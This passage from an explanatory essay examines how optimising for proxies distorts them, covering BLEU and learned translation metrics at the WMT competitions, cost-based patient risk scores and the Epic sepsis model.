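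These results support the criticism that BLEU is coarse and show that the field overestimated it, but they don't show that BLEU got worse through use. If optimising for BLEU had steadily made it less reliable, its correlation with human judgements should have fallen over the years. Mathur and colleagues cite a review in which the correlation for German and English changed every year from 2006 to 2016, while BLEU itself stayed much the same. The correlation was low for most of the years up to 2012, possibly because strong rule-based systems were competing and tended to get low BLEU scores. Most metrics agreed well with human judges on the neural systems that later replaced them. Because the mix of systems changed so much, optimisation may still have done some damage, but the pattern doesn't look like a steady decline.

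### Training on BLEU

A better test of the second charge is to optimise one system for BLEU and ask people whether its translations improved. Developers of statistical systems had long used BLEU to set a limited number of weights. In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) used it to train an entire neural network.

Ordinary training raises the probability that the network assigns to each next word of the reference. *Minimum risk training* works on whole translations. The network generates up to 100 candidate translations y of a source sentence x, and the program gives each a loss Δ(y), which is the negative of a BLEU score adapted to single sentences. Training then reduces the expected loss, or risk:

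risk = Σ P(y | x) × Δ(y)

Shen and colleagues illustrate this with three candidates whose losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A network that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Raising the best candidate's probability to 0.7 and reducing the others to 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83.

On Chinese–English test sets, this raised BLEU by up to 7.2 points over ordinary training. Two people compared the old and new translations of 100 sentences without knowing which was which. They preferred the new one for about 54 sentences and the old one for about 23, and called the rest equal. The sample is small, but chance would rarely produce such a margin, so the translations improved even though BLEU had become the target.

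The results depended on which metric was used as the training target. Shen and colleagues also trained on TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. TER improved, but the score on a variant of BLEU fell from 8.26 to 6.02, well below its level after ordinary training. Training on BLEU improved all three metrics. Because all three compare words with a reference, their agreement is weaker evidence of better translation than the human comparison is.

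Google's researchers had less success with a stronger system. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* describes a second training stage that used reinforcement learning, with a sentence-level variant of BLEU as the reward. The table gives the paper's English–French results, with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

| System | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
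| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |

Replacing the older system with the neural one raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the human rating by 0.59. Reinforcement learning then raised BLEU by another 0.81 points. At the same rate, the human rating should have risen by about 0.14, but it fell by 0.02. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) suggests that 500 sentences may have been too few to show such a small change. It also suggests that BLEU may not have matched quality as people perceive it. Google's researchers left the reinforcement-learning stage out of their experiments on production data.

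*Beyond BLEU* (2019) kept minimum risk training but replaced BLEU as the target with a score for similarity of meaning. Translators rated 200 sentences per language and preferred the new system's translations to those from BLEU and ordinary training in every language except Turkish, where the new system kept repeating itself. These results show that BLEU was not the best target available, but they don't show that training on it made translations worse.

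*Climbing Mount BLEU* (Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann, 2016) showed that raising BLEU can make translations worse. The researchers used a program that randomly changed phrases and word order in German–English output from a standard statistical system, keeping a change only if it raised BLEU against the reference. After about 34 million proposed changes, the mean score across 52 documents had risen from 19.3 to 50.4. The researchers then compared the old and new versions of 100 sentences without knowing which was which. They judged 59 of the new versions worse, 23 better and 18 equal, and the worse ones were often much worse.

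One reference translation read "in this sense, the measures will partially undermine the american democratic system". A program searching for higher BLEU scores produced "the democratic system in this sense, the measures partially undermine the american". Callison-Burch and colleagues had described such shuffled fragments ten years earlier as a theoretical possibility. Ordinary systems rarely output them, so this weakness in BLEU did little harm until a program began such a search.

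This is the clearest evidence that optimisation can destroy BLEU's value as a measure, because the sentences and references stayed the same and only the pressure to score well changed. It is also an extreme case, because the program could consult the references for the sentences it was translating, which no system in use can do, and Smith and colleagues had switched off the components that normally favour fluent English. The three experiments on BLEU training produced a gain for Shen and colleagues, no gain at Google, and a loss here. These results seem to follow the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured for reward models, but the experiments used different systems, languages and methods, so nobody can place them on one curve.

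### BLEU as the field's target

Researchers also optimised for BLEU when they decided which results to publish. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, read 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. BLEU appeared in 98.8 per cent of them, and 74.3 per cent used no other metric and no human evaluation. In the last two years of that period, the share using only BLEU was 82.1 per cent. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics that they claimed were better, but 89 per cent never appeared in another translation paper at those conferences.

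Checks that might have caught a misleading score also became rarer. The share of papers that tested whether their differences in score could be due to chance peaked at 65 per cent in 2011 and dropped sharply after 2016. By 2019 and 2020, nearly 40 per cent of papers compared their scores with figures copied from earlier work. This is risky because BLEU depends on how researchers prepare the text. Marie and colleagues raised the score of one set of Japanese–English translations from 25.5 to 27.8 just by splitting words and standardising punctuation differently. That gain was larger than most of those that papers reported as progress.

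Relying on BLEU alone would have meant choosing the wrong winner for Japanese–English translation in the 2020 WMT competition. The top system by BLEU led by a statistically significant 1.1 points, but human judges ranked the runner-up first. The runner-up also scored highest on chrF, a metric that compares runs of characters.

Marie and colleagues assume that researchers stayed with BLEU because its numbers were familiar and let them compare results with earlier papers. Reviewers added pressure, and one wrote of being "rather suspicious" of a paper that gave results for another metric but not for BLEU. This fits Campbell's other claim, about damage to the process that a measure is meant to monitor, in this case research, though it involves no fraud and doesn't show that BLEU itself became less accurate. The field may have lost good ideas as a result. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested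 revisiting work on grammar and word meanings that had failed to raise BLEU scores, since human judges might have seen an improvement.

### The case for BLEU and its present standing

Translation improved during the years when researchers relied on BLEU. Graham, in *Assessing Natural Language Processing*, reports that human ratings of systems for European languages rose by an average of 10 per cent over five years. Google's neural system beat its predecessor in human evaluations as well as on BLEU. Because people rated the translations, these gains can't be artefacts of BLEU. They don't prove that BLEU caused the progress, but they would be hard to explain if researchers had consistently gone the wrong way by following it. In 2018 the original BLEU paper received a Test-of-Time award from a leading computational linguistics conference.

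Despite their criticisms, Callison-Burch and colleagues thought BLEU was suitable for tracking broad changes to a single system, for comparing systems that work in similar ways, and for tuning a system's weights until someone found a better metric. They objected to using it to compare very different kinds of system, or to look for improvements that word overlap can't measure.

Researchers developed better metrics, including learned metrics, which are models trained to predict human ratings. Mathur and colleagues recommended in 2020 that researchers stop using BLEU. The report on WMT's 2022 metrics competition, listed in *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026), had "Stop Using BLEU" in its title. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) notes that virtually all translation papers reported BLEU until recently, and describes the scores as a valuable historical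 record.

WMT no longer uses BLEU to rank systems. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) combined learned metrics with language models acting as judges. They used a word-and-character overlap score only for Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had established that the newer metrics were reliable, and they warned that this score, like BLEU, had repeatedly correlated poorly with human judgement. The automatic ranking was provisional, and the organisers based the official one on human ratings wherever they could afford them.

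## Learned translation metrics used as training targets

Developers now select and train translation systems with learned metrics, which predict human ratings. These look like safer targets than BLEU, because many of BLEU's faults come from comparing words rather than meanings. Human raters have confirmed some of the resulting gains, but at WMT's yearly competition the scores of such systems have also risen well above what their quality justifies.

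### How a learned metric is trained

A learned metric usually starts as a language model that has already been trained on text in many languages. Its developers collect translations that people have rated, and give the model the source text x, the translation y, usually a reference r, and the human rating h. Training adjusts the model until its prediction m(x, y, r) comes close to h, typically by reducing the average of

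(m(x, y, r) − h)²

Once trained, the metric can predict ratings for translations that nobody has rated. It can give credit for a paraphrase such as "Aspirin must be avoided by this patient", which shares few words with the reference. COMET, XCOMET, MetricX and BLEURT are metrics of this kind.

Some learned metrics, such as CometKiwi, work without a reference, which is called *quality estimation*. They can score a translation of any text, so a system can use them while translating new text. GEMBA also works without a reference but isn't trained on ratings. It is a prompt that tells a general language model to find the errors in a translation and score it.

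A metric can predict translation ratings fairly well by detecting how difficult the source text is, because hard texts tend to get worse translations. But this doesn't help in choosing between two translations of the same sentence. Researchers have trained a model to predict translation quality from the source text alone, and WMT's organisers used it in 2025 to pick difficult texts for the competition.

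A learned metric can also fail when a program searching for high scores produces translations unlike those the metric was trained on. Gao and colleagues' reward models failed in the same way.

### Three ways to optimise for a metric

The simplest method is *reranking*, which is best-of-n sampling with a quality estimation metric as the proxy.

*Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding* makes it possible to use metrics that need a reference. The system has no reference for a new text, so it compares each candidate with all the others, as if each of them were the reference in turn. With n candidates in a set C, and u(y, y′) as the metric's score for y when y′ serves as the reference, the system outputs

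ŷ = the y in C with the highest value of (1/(n − 1)) × Σ u(y, y′), summed over the other candidates y′

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is based on the idea that a good translation should resemble the other plausible ones. "Risk" here means expected loss, as it does in minimum risk training, but MBR decoding leaves the network unchanged and only affects which output it returns.

In an invented example, a system produces three translations (A, B and C) of the French sentence "Le train part à 15 h 40", and the metric is largely insensitive to differences in digits. The metric gives 0.92 to the pair A and B, 0.90 to B and C, and 0.84 to A and C.

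| Candidate | Average score | Average if a mismatched time cost 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: "The train departs at 15:40" | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| B: "The train leaves at 15:50" | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| C: "The train leaves the station at 15:40" | 0.87 | 0.77 |

B wins because its wording lies between that of the other two, even though it has the wrong time and the others have the right one. A wins if the penalty for mismatched times is larger.

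The third method is reinforcement learning with the metric as the reward. In one common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the network generates a group of translations for the same source text. The algorithm then raises the probability of the translations that score above the group's average.

These methods are now routine. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) shows that 11 of 36 teams used MBR decoding and nine separately reported quality estimation. Fifteen teams reported elaborate filtering of their training data, for example by keeping only sentence pairs that a metric or a language model scored highly. The organisers made this easier by publishing CometKiwi scores for most of the recommended training data, and they used a later version of CometKiwi in the automatic ranking. A metric can therefore affect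 a system through its training data before anyone tries to raise the system's score on that metric.

### Real gains and hidden errors

Optimising for a learned metric can improve translations. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag and colleagues (2022) used the learned metric BLEURT for minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. Human evaluation showed significant improvements over the usual method, which searches for the translation to which the model assigns the highest probability. The new translations scored worse on BLEU, which measures word overlap, so anyone relying on BLEU would have rejected a change that human raters favoured.

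Updating a translation model's weights to score better on a learned metric can also improve its translations. Direct Quality Optimization, described in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, uses a quality estimation model as a stand-in for human preferences. Its developers checked the improvement with both human evaluation and automatic metrics. Tuning a multilingual model on only some of its languages improved translation in all of them. The gains in the other languages are hard to explain as a trick learned for particular sentences.

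Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used optimisation to look for faults in COMET. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, they applied MBR decoding with COMET to English and German and found that the metric was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. Adding artificial examples of such errors to its training data did not fully fix the problem. The fault existed before anyone optimised for COMET, but optimisation makes it matter more. If a system rarely gets numbers wrong, the fault rarely affects its score, whereas MBR decoding searches through many candidates, and COMET may not penalise a wrong number enough to rule out those that contain one.

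Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used minimum risk training with several metrics and found that training on BLEURT could lead a network to produce "universal translations", which score well whatever the source sentence means. Human raters would reject these outputs. Ordinary systems don't produce them, so BLEURT's good record on ordinary translations did not show how it would score them. This is a clear case of the extremal route. Yan and colleagues traced the fault partly to biases in the metric's training data and reduced it by adding constraints on individual words.

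*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared metric scores with human ratings and found that checking a system with a different learned metric does not reliably detect such inflation. The metric used for decoding overestimated the quality of the resulting translations, but so did other learned metrics. Metrics built from similar models and trained on similar ratings are likely to share some errors. Human raters gave better scores to translations decoded with several metrics together than to those decoded with a single metric.

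Pombal and colleagues (2025) call this problem *metric interference* in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*. They studied both training data filtering and decoding, and found that interference strongly distorted scores for individual translations even when the evaluation metric differed from the one used for tuning. Evaluators therefore need to do more than confirm that a developer never trained on the exact metric in use.

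### The 2024 and 2025 competitions

WMT is the best place to see this problem in practice because many teams enter and professional raters check a large part of the results. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that Unbabel-Tower70B came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs. Human raters placed it among the winners for eight pairs, and placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, among the winners for nine. The organisers thought the mismatch likely arose because the system used COMET for MBR decoding and they used COMET for the automatic ranking.

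Eight wins out of 11 is still a very good result, and no other team that entered did better. COMET scores correctly indicated that the system was strong, but failed to separate the strongest systems from one another.

For 2025 the organisers broadened the automatic ranking to five scores:

- XCOMET and MetricX, which are learned metrics that use a reference
- CometKiwi, which is a learned metric that does not
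- GEMBA with GPT-4.1 as judge
- GEMBA with Command A, a language model from the company Cohere, as judge

For the preliminary ranking, Kocmi and colleagues took each metric, subtracted the median system's score, and divided by the distance between the 25th percentile and the top score, so that a few terrible systems could not distort the scale. They then averaged the five scaled scores with equal weights. They included GEMBA partly to reduce the advantage of systems that rerank their output with learned metrics, but noted when they published the ranking that some entrants had used GEMBA itself as a reward.

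Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system built on Tencent's Hunyuan model, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Its developers had trained it by GRPO, with a reward that combined scores from a larger version of XCOMET and from GEMBA, which used DeepSeek V3 as the judge. The automatic ranking included metrics closely related to both.

The human evaluation covered 16 language pairs. For 14 of them, raters marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. The table compares Shy-hunyuan-MT with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking in the last column includes the professional human translation as an entry, and gives a range where it did not separate neighbouring entries.

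| Language pair | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Shy-hunyuan-MT's place with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 1.7 | 19 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 3.2 | 11–16 |
| English–Icelandic | 77.6 | 63.2 | 5 |
| English–Estonian | 78.8 | 70.3 | 5–6 |
| English–Japanese | 85.8 | 79.9 | 8–12 |
| English–Maasai | 9.8 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Czech–German | 90.7 | 87.2 | 4–7 |
| English–Russian | 83.4 | 80.2 | 2 |
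| English–Serbian | 94.2 | 92.2 | 2–4 |
| English–Ukrainian | 90.3 | 88.4 | 4–5 |
| English–Czech | 88.7 | 87.1 | 2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 92.9 | 91.8 | 2–3 |
| English–Italian | 79.4 | 78.7 | 1–4 |
| English–Chinese | 83.8 | 88.2 | 2–4 |

In the other two pairs, raters subtracted points for each error. For English–Korean, Shy-hunyuan-MT scored −2.5 and Gemini scored −2.7, and the ranking did not separate them. For Japanese–Chinese, Shy-hunyuan-MT scored −6.1 and Gemini scored −4.4.

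Gemini was in the top group in 14 of the 16 language pairs, though raters ranked the human translation above it in four of those. The organisers describe Shy-hunyuan-MT's performance as considerably lower than that of the top-rated systems. That is fair for Arabic, Bhojpuri and Icelandic, but the gap was under four points in about half of the pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT won ten language pairs in the separate category for smaller, openly released systems. Raters also put it ahead of GPT-4.1 in Russian, Czech and Chinese.

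A re-examination of the Serbian translations supports the view that much of this quality was real. One researcher with translation experience reviewed 40 documents from nine entries, marking unusually natural passages as well as errors. Only 15 translated segments had no errors. Gemini produced seven, Shy-hunyuan-MT five and the human translators three. By this count, a system trained on metrics was at least close to a professional translator, but the count depends on one person's judgement.

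The organisers suggest that the training signal may explain Shy-hunyuan-MT's drop from the automatic to the human ranking. They saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics for training or reranking. But Algharb, which used both MBR decoding and quality estimation, ranked first with human raters for English–Chinese after placing no higher than fourth in the automatic ranking.

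Bhojpuri and Maasai need a separate explanation because their automatic rankings relied only on chrF++, which measures word and character overlap. chrF++ correctly ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT low for Bhojpuri. It ranked the system first for Maasai, although no one has reported that its developers trained on chrF++. Raters scored even the best Maasai translations below 10, and many systems wrote Swahili instead. The use of a weak measure on very poor translations seems enough to explain the Maasai result without Campbell's law.

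### English to Egyptian Arabic

The learned metrics' largest failure was in Egyptian Arabic. The table shows five of the 18 systems that raters assessed, and higher numbers are better in every column. The last row shows the rank correlation between each metric and the human scores across all 18 systems, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| System | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX | Command A as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human score |
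|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
| CommandA-WMT | 0.621 | 0.311 | −7.0 | 77.8 | 75.4 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 | 60.6 |
| Command A | 0.533 | 0.238 | −8.5 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 0.265 | −7.8 | 78.4 | 84.1 | 77.0 |
| *Rank correlation, 18 systems* | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | |

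A buyer choosing a system by CometKiwi would have done better to reverse its ranking. All three learned metrics gave Shy-hunyuan-MT their highest score, though it tied with another system on CometKiwi. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, scored it nearly ten points below Gemini. Because the automatic ranking weighted the metrics and judges equally, the three learned metrics outweighed the two judges, and Shy-hunyuan-MT finished first. GPT-4.1, which the raters preferred among the systems, finished tenth.

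The cause was probably dialect. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and official documents, instead of the Egyptian Arabic the task asked for. Quality estimation metrics usually receive the source and the translation but no label for the target language, so they can't detect that a fluent translation is in the wrong variety. The prompt for the GEMBA judges named the target language, which may be why they did better, though even GPT-4.1 gave 75.0 to output that the raters considered almost worthless.

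The three Arabic annotators were consistent with one another. Their scores on a shared set of translations had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.23 among the English–Chinese annotators. But the Arabic scores depend on a strict reading of the task. An Egyptian reader can usually understand formal Arabic, and a client who wanted formal Arabic might have been satisfied with output that scored 3.2 here.

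Part of this failure would have happened without any optimisation. The organisers themselves prompted AyaExpanse-8B, a general model, for translations. Raters gave it 2.0, yet its CometKiwi score of 0.596 was well above GPT-4.1's. The metric was already a poor measure of translation quality for Egyptian Arabic, just as BLEU was poor at detecting a missing "not".

The effect of optimisation is clearer from a comparison of Command A with CommandA-WMT, a version that Cohere adapted for the competition with preference tuning, synthetic training data, MBR decoding and reasoning. In Egyptian Arabic, the adaptation raised all three learned metrics and moved the system from about ninth to about fourth on the scale of the automatic ranking, but its score from human evaluators fell from 74.0 to 34.6. The score GPT-4.1 gave it as a judge also fell, from 80.0 to 75.4. The original model had often written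 acceptable Egyptian Arabic, so the adaptation made it worse at the task.

The same adaptation mostly helped in other language pairs. Raters assessed both versions in several of them, and the automatic ranking favoured the adapted version in every one. Its human score rose from 76.4 to 82.6 for English–Czech, from 84.0 to 86.3 for English–Ukrainian and from 86.4 to 88.7 for Czech–Ukrainian, but fell from 86.8 to 85.6 for Czech–German. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of metrics, because Cohere changed several things at once. But the results fit the view that optimising for a metric helps most where the metric is sound, and can do great harm in a language where the metric rewards the wrong thing.

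### When the metric decides what people check

In 2025 the automatic ranking also determined which systems the raters saw. The organisers first chose the eight highest-ranked small, open systems, then added the highest-ranked remaining systems until they had about 18. Every other system kept its automatic rank as its official result.

Filtering the systems by metric before human evaluation had a practical purpose. At the recorded pace, rating the English–Chinese entries took roughly 200 hours, and another 20 systems were waiting. But such a filter assumes that the metric can at least identify bad systems, which it failed to do in Egyptian Arabic. IRB-MT ranked only 22nd of 37 in the preliminary ranking and got in through the places reserved for small, open systems, while five larger systems with better automatic ranks were left out. The raters then placed IRB-MT sixth among the 18 systems,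 with a score of 51.9.

Nobody knows how many other good Egyptian translations the filter removed. It excluded 19 systems, including Gemma 3 12B, the model on which IRB-MT was built. Human evaluation can correct the automatic ranking only for the systems it covers. The filter also gave even developers who cared only about the human result a reason to optimise for the metrics, since a low automatic rank could keep their system out of the human evaluation.

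The organisers also tested whether a system could raise its CometKiwi score by copying the English source, since the metric receives no label for the target language. Plain copies scored 0.23, against 0.55 for the human references. Partial copies fell in between and scored about the same as translations with the copied part left blank, so copying gave no advantage.

The organisers measured how far the five metrics disagreed. For each paragraph, they divided the systems into ten equal bands by each metric's score. In more than half of cases, the same translation was at least four bands apart on two of the metrics. This suggests that averaging the metrics may hide substantial disagreement, and the organisers call for further study before anyone relies on such metrics for automatic ranking.

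### The 2026 rules and what followed

The organisers responded by giving automatic metrics a smaller role. WMT (2026) announced that raters would assess all main entries except broken outliers, and that there would be no preliminary ranking based on automatic scores. If far too many teams entered, the organisers might still drop the worst systems outside the small, open category. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, told prospective entrants that automatic metrics would no longer be used to reduce the number of entries.

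To make this affordable, the organisers planned to compare systems directly and to rate weaker systems less and less often as results came in. Human ratings, rather than metric scores, would then determine which systems were rated less. Many language pairs were to have no human reference, which rules out the metrics that need one. The findings paper is subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale" on the November 2026 programme listed by Machine Translate's *WMT26*, so the organisers evidently carried out the main part of the plan.

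The organisers still recommended the previous year's small, open systems as starting points for new entrants, named Shy-hunyuan-MT as the best of them, and offered a tutorial. The recommendation is reasonable given Shy-hunyuan-MT's human evaluation scores in most languages. But systems built on it may inherit any tendencies it acquired from XCOMET and GEMBA, even if their developers never used either metric.

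Researchers still use reranking, and some are trying to make it match human judgement more closely. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a method that compares candidate translations with each other in a round robin instead of scoring each one separately. Its choices correlated much better with human judgements than those of the standard methods.

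Learned metrics are still poor at telling good translations apart. *In the Blind* (2026) took the translation that raters had scored highest for each paragraph in the 2025 competition, and compared the metrics' scores for these translations with the human scores. The correlation was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for XCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because correlations shrink when all the translations are good. But when picking the better of two translations, all three metrics agreed with raters only 56 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

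Results from the 2026 evaluation of metrics suggest that the older learned metrics no longer outperform those based on character and word overlap. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces these results for eight language pairs. The scores measure how well each metric's comparisons between systems match those of human raters, with 1 as the maximum.

| Metric | Agreement with raters on systems |
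|---|---|
| Best language models as judges | about 0.92 |
| chrF (character overlap) | 0.89 |
| A variant of BLEU | 0.89 |
| COMET-22 | 0.86 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.82 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.72 |

XCOMET-XXL had been part of Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward, and the organisers had supplied CometKiwi-22 scores with the training data. The order in the table is consistent with Goodhart's law. Heavy use may have made these two metrics less reliable, while BLEU and chrF may have recovered once developers stopped optimising for them. But there are other explanations. The 2026 competition had new languages, and it counted failure to follow instructions as an error, which a metric from 2022 was never trained to detect. CometKiwi also works without a reference, although the best language-model judges in the table did too.

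Developers have begun to use language-model judges as they once used COMET. The Hunyuan team built a judge called TransRubric, which lists the errors in a translation before scoring it, and wanted it "both to measure progress and to guide model development". In their main comparison, each TransRubric score is the average of two judges, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The same model was also one of the translators being compared, and with reasoning switched on it had the highest average score, 94.1. When the Hunyuan team scored the same benchmarks using GEMBA and a judge from OpenAI, DeepSeek's model came fourth, less than a point behind the leader. The comparison included no human ratings to show which ranking was right.

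## Patient risk scores trained on costs and on recorded diagnoses

Developers of medical risk scores rarely have data as direct as the human ratings used to train translation metrics. They train a model on records that hospitals kept for treatment and billing, and choose one recorded value, the *label*, for it to predict. Training fits the predictions to the label as closely as it can, so the choice of label determines the proxy. For example, a model trained to predict medical bills predicts bills, even if the hospital calls its output a health risk score.

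### What medical records leave out

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, argue that health data measure both a model's inputs and its outcomes imperfectly, and that a model trained on such data can reproduce and even magnify existing errors. "We almost never observe the thing that we really care about," Obermeyer says in Discover's *how bias can creep into health care algorithms and data*. Records show whom doctors tested and treated, which is not the same as who was ill. A heart attack that the patient doesn't notice and no doctor diagnoses never enters the record.

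Beer's *On the Hazards of Proxies II* uses stroke as an example. A stroke is recorded in the data only if the patient has symptoms, seeks care, and is tested and diagnosed. In the model the paper discusses, past accidental injuries, colonoscopies and sinusitis all predicted stroke. These are unlikely to cause strokes, but they identify people who go to the doctor.

Leaving aside wrong diagnoses, the chance of a recorded stroke is

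P(recorded stroke) = P(stroke) × P(diagnosis, given a stroke)

Suppose one patient has a 2 per cent risk of stroke and a 90 per cent chance of being diagnosed if it happens, while another has a 3 per cent risk and a 50 per cent chance of being diagnosed. Their chances of a recorded stroke are 1.8 and 1.5 per cent, so a model that predicted recorded strokes perfectly would rank the first patient as higher risk, even though the second is more likely to have a stroke. Testing the model on new records wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those records also omit undiagnosed strokes.

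### Cost as a stand-in for need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial algorithm that selects patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and the hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015.

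The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical spending in the next year. It was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3 per cent. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

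The score could predict cost accurately and still be biased as a measure of illness, because less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other barriers to care, such as transport, work, childcare, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

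To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The proportion of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They then trained three new models in the same way on different labels, again without using race. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest in data held back from training.

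| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. The highest figure is still well below the simulation's 46.5 per cent, probably because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, while a model has to predict them.

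Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the most predicted illnesses in each band, 26.9 per cent.

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million patients. The manufacturer found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

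There was some justification for predicting cost, since the programmes exist partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it. But care management works mainly by preventing medical crises, so avoidable cost would have been a better label even for a hospital that cared only about money. The illness label also has a weakness, because a condition counts only once someone has diagnosed it. If Black patients see doctors less often, more of their illnesses probably go unrecorded, and a model trained on the records would still underestimate their needs.

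The cost label was wrong from the start, so this is not a case of Campbell's law. Researchers had known about the gap in spending for at least two decades, and nobody changed patients' bills to get a better score, as the causal route would require. Optimisation made the fault matter more, because a model that fits cost closely turns a gap in past spending into a gap in future care. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, say this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. This algorithm would have passed the usual check, which compares predictions with the label.

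### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, a severe response to infection damages the organs. About one in three people who die in American hospitals have it, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, built a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. Accuracy for such models usually means AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

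In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the university published an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model and found an AUROC of 0.63. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the alert threshold Wong's team tested, the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The model flagged nearly one patient in five, and staff would have had to assess about eight of those flagged to find one case.

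Much of the disagreement was about how to label sepsis. Epic's developers had identified it from billing codes, whose use varies across hospitals and departments. They had also dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said the model therefore predicted sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare, the federal health insurer, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

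Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and did not accuse Epic of a miscalculation. Later results support Singh's explanation. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, much as Epic had, and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The two studies also used different hospitals, so the difference in labels may not explain the whole gap between their results.

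### Accuracy before clinicians act

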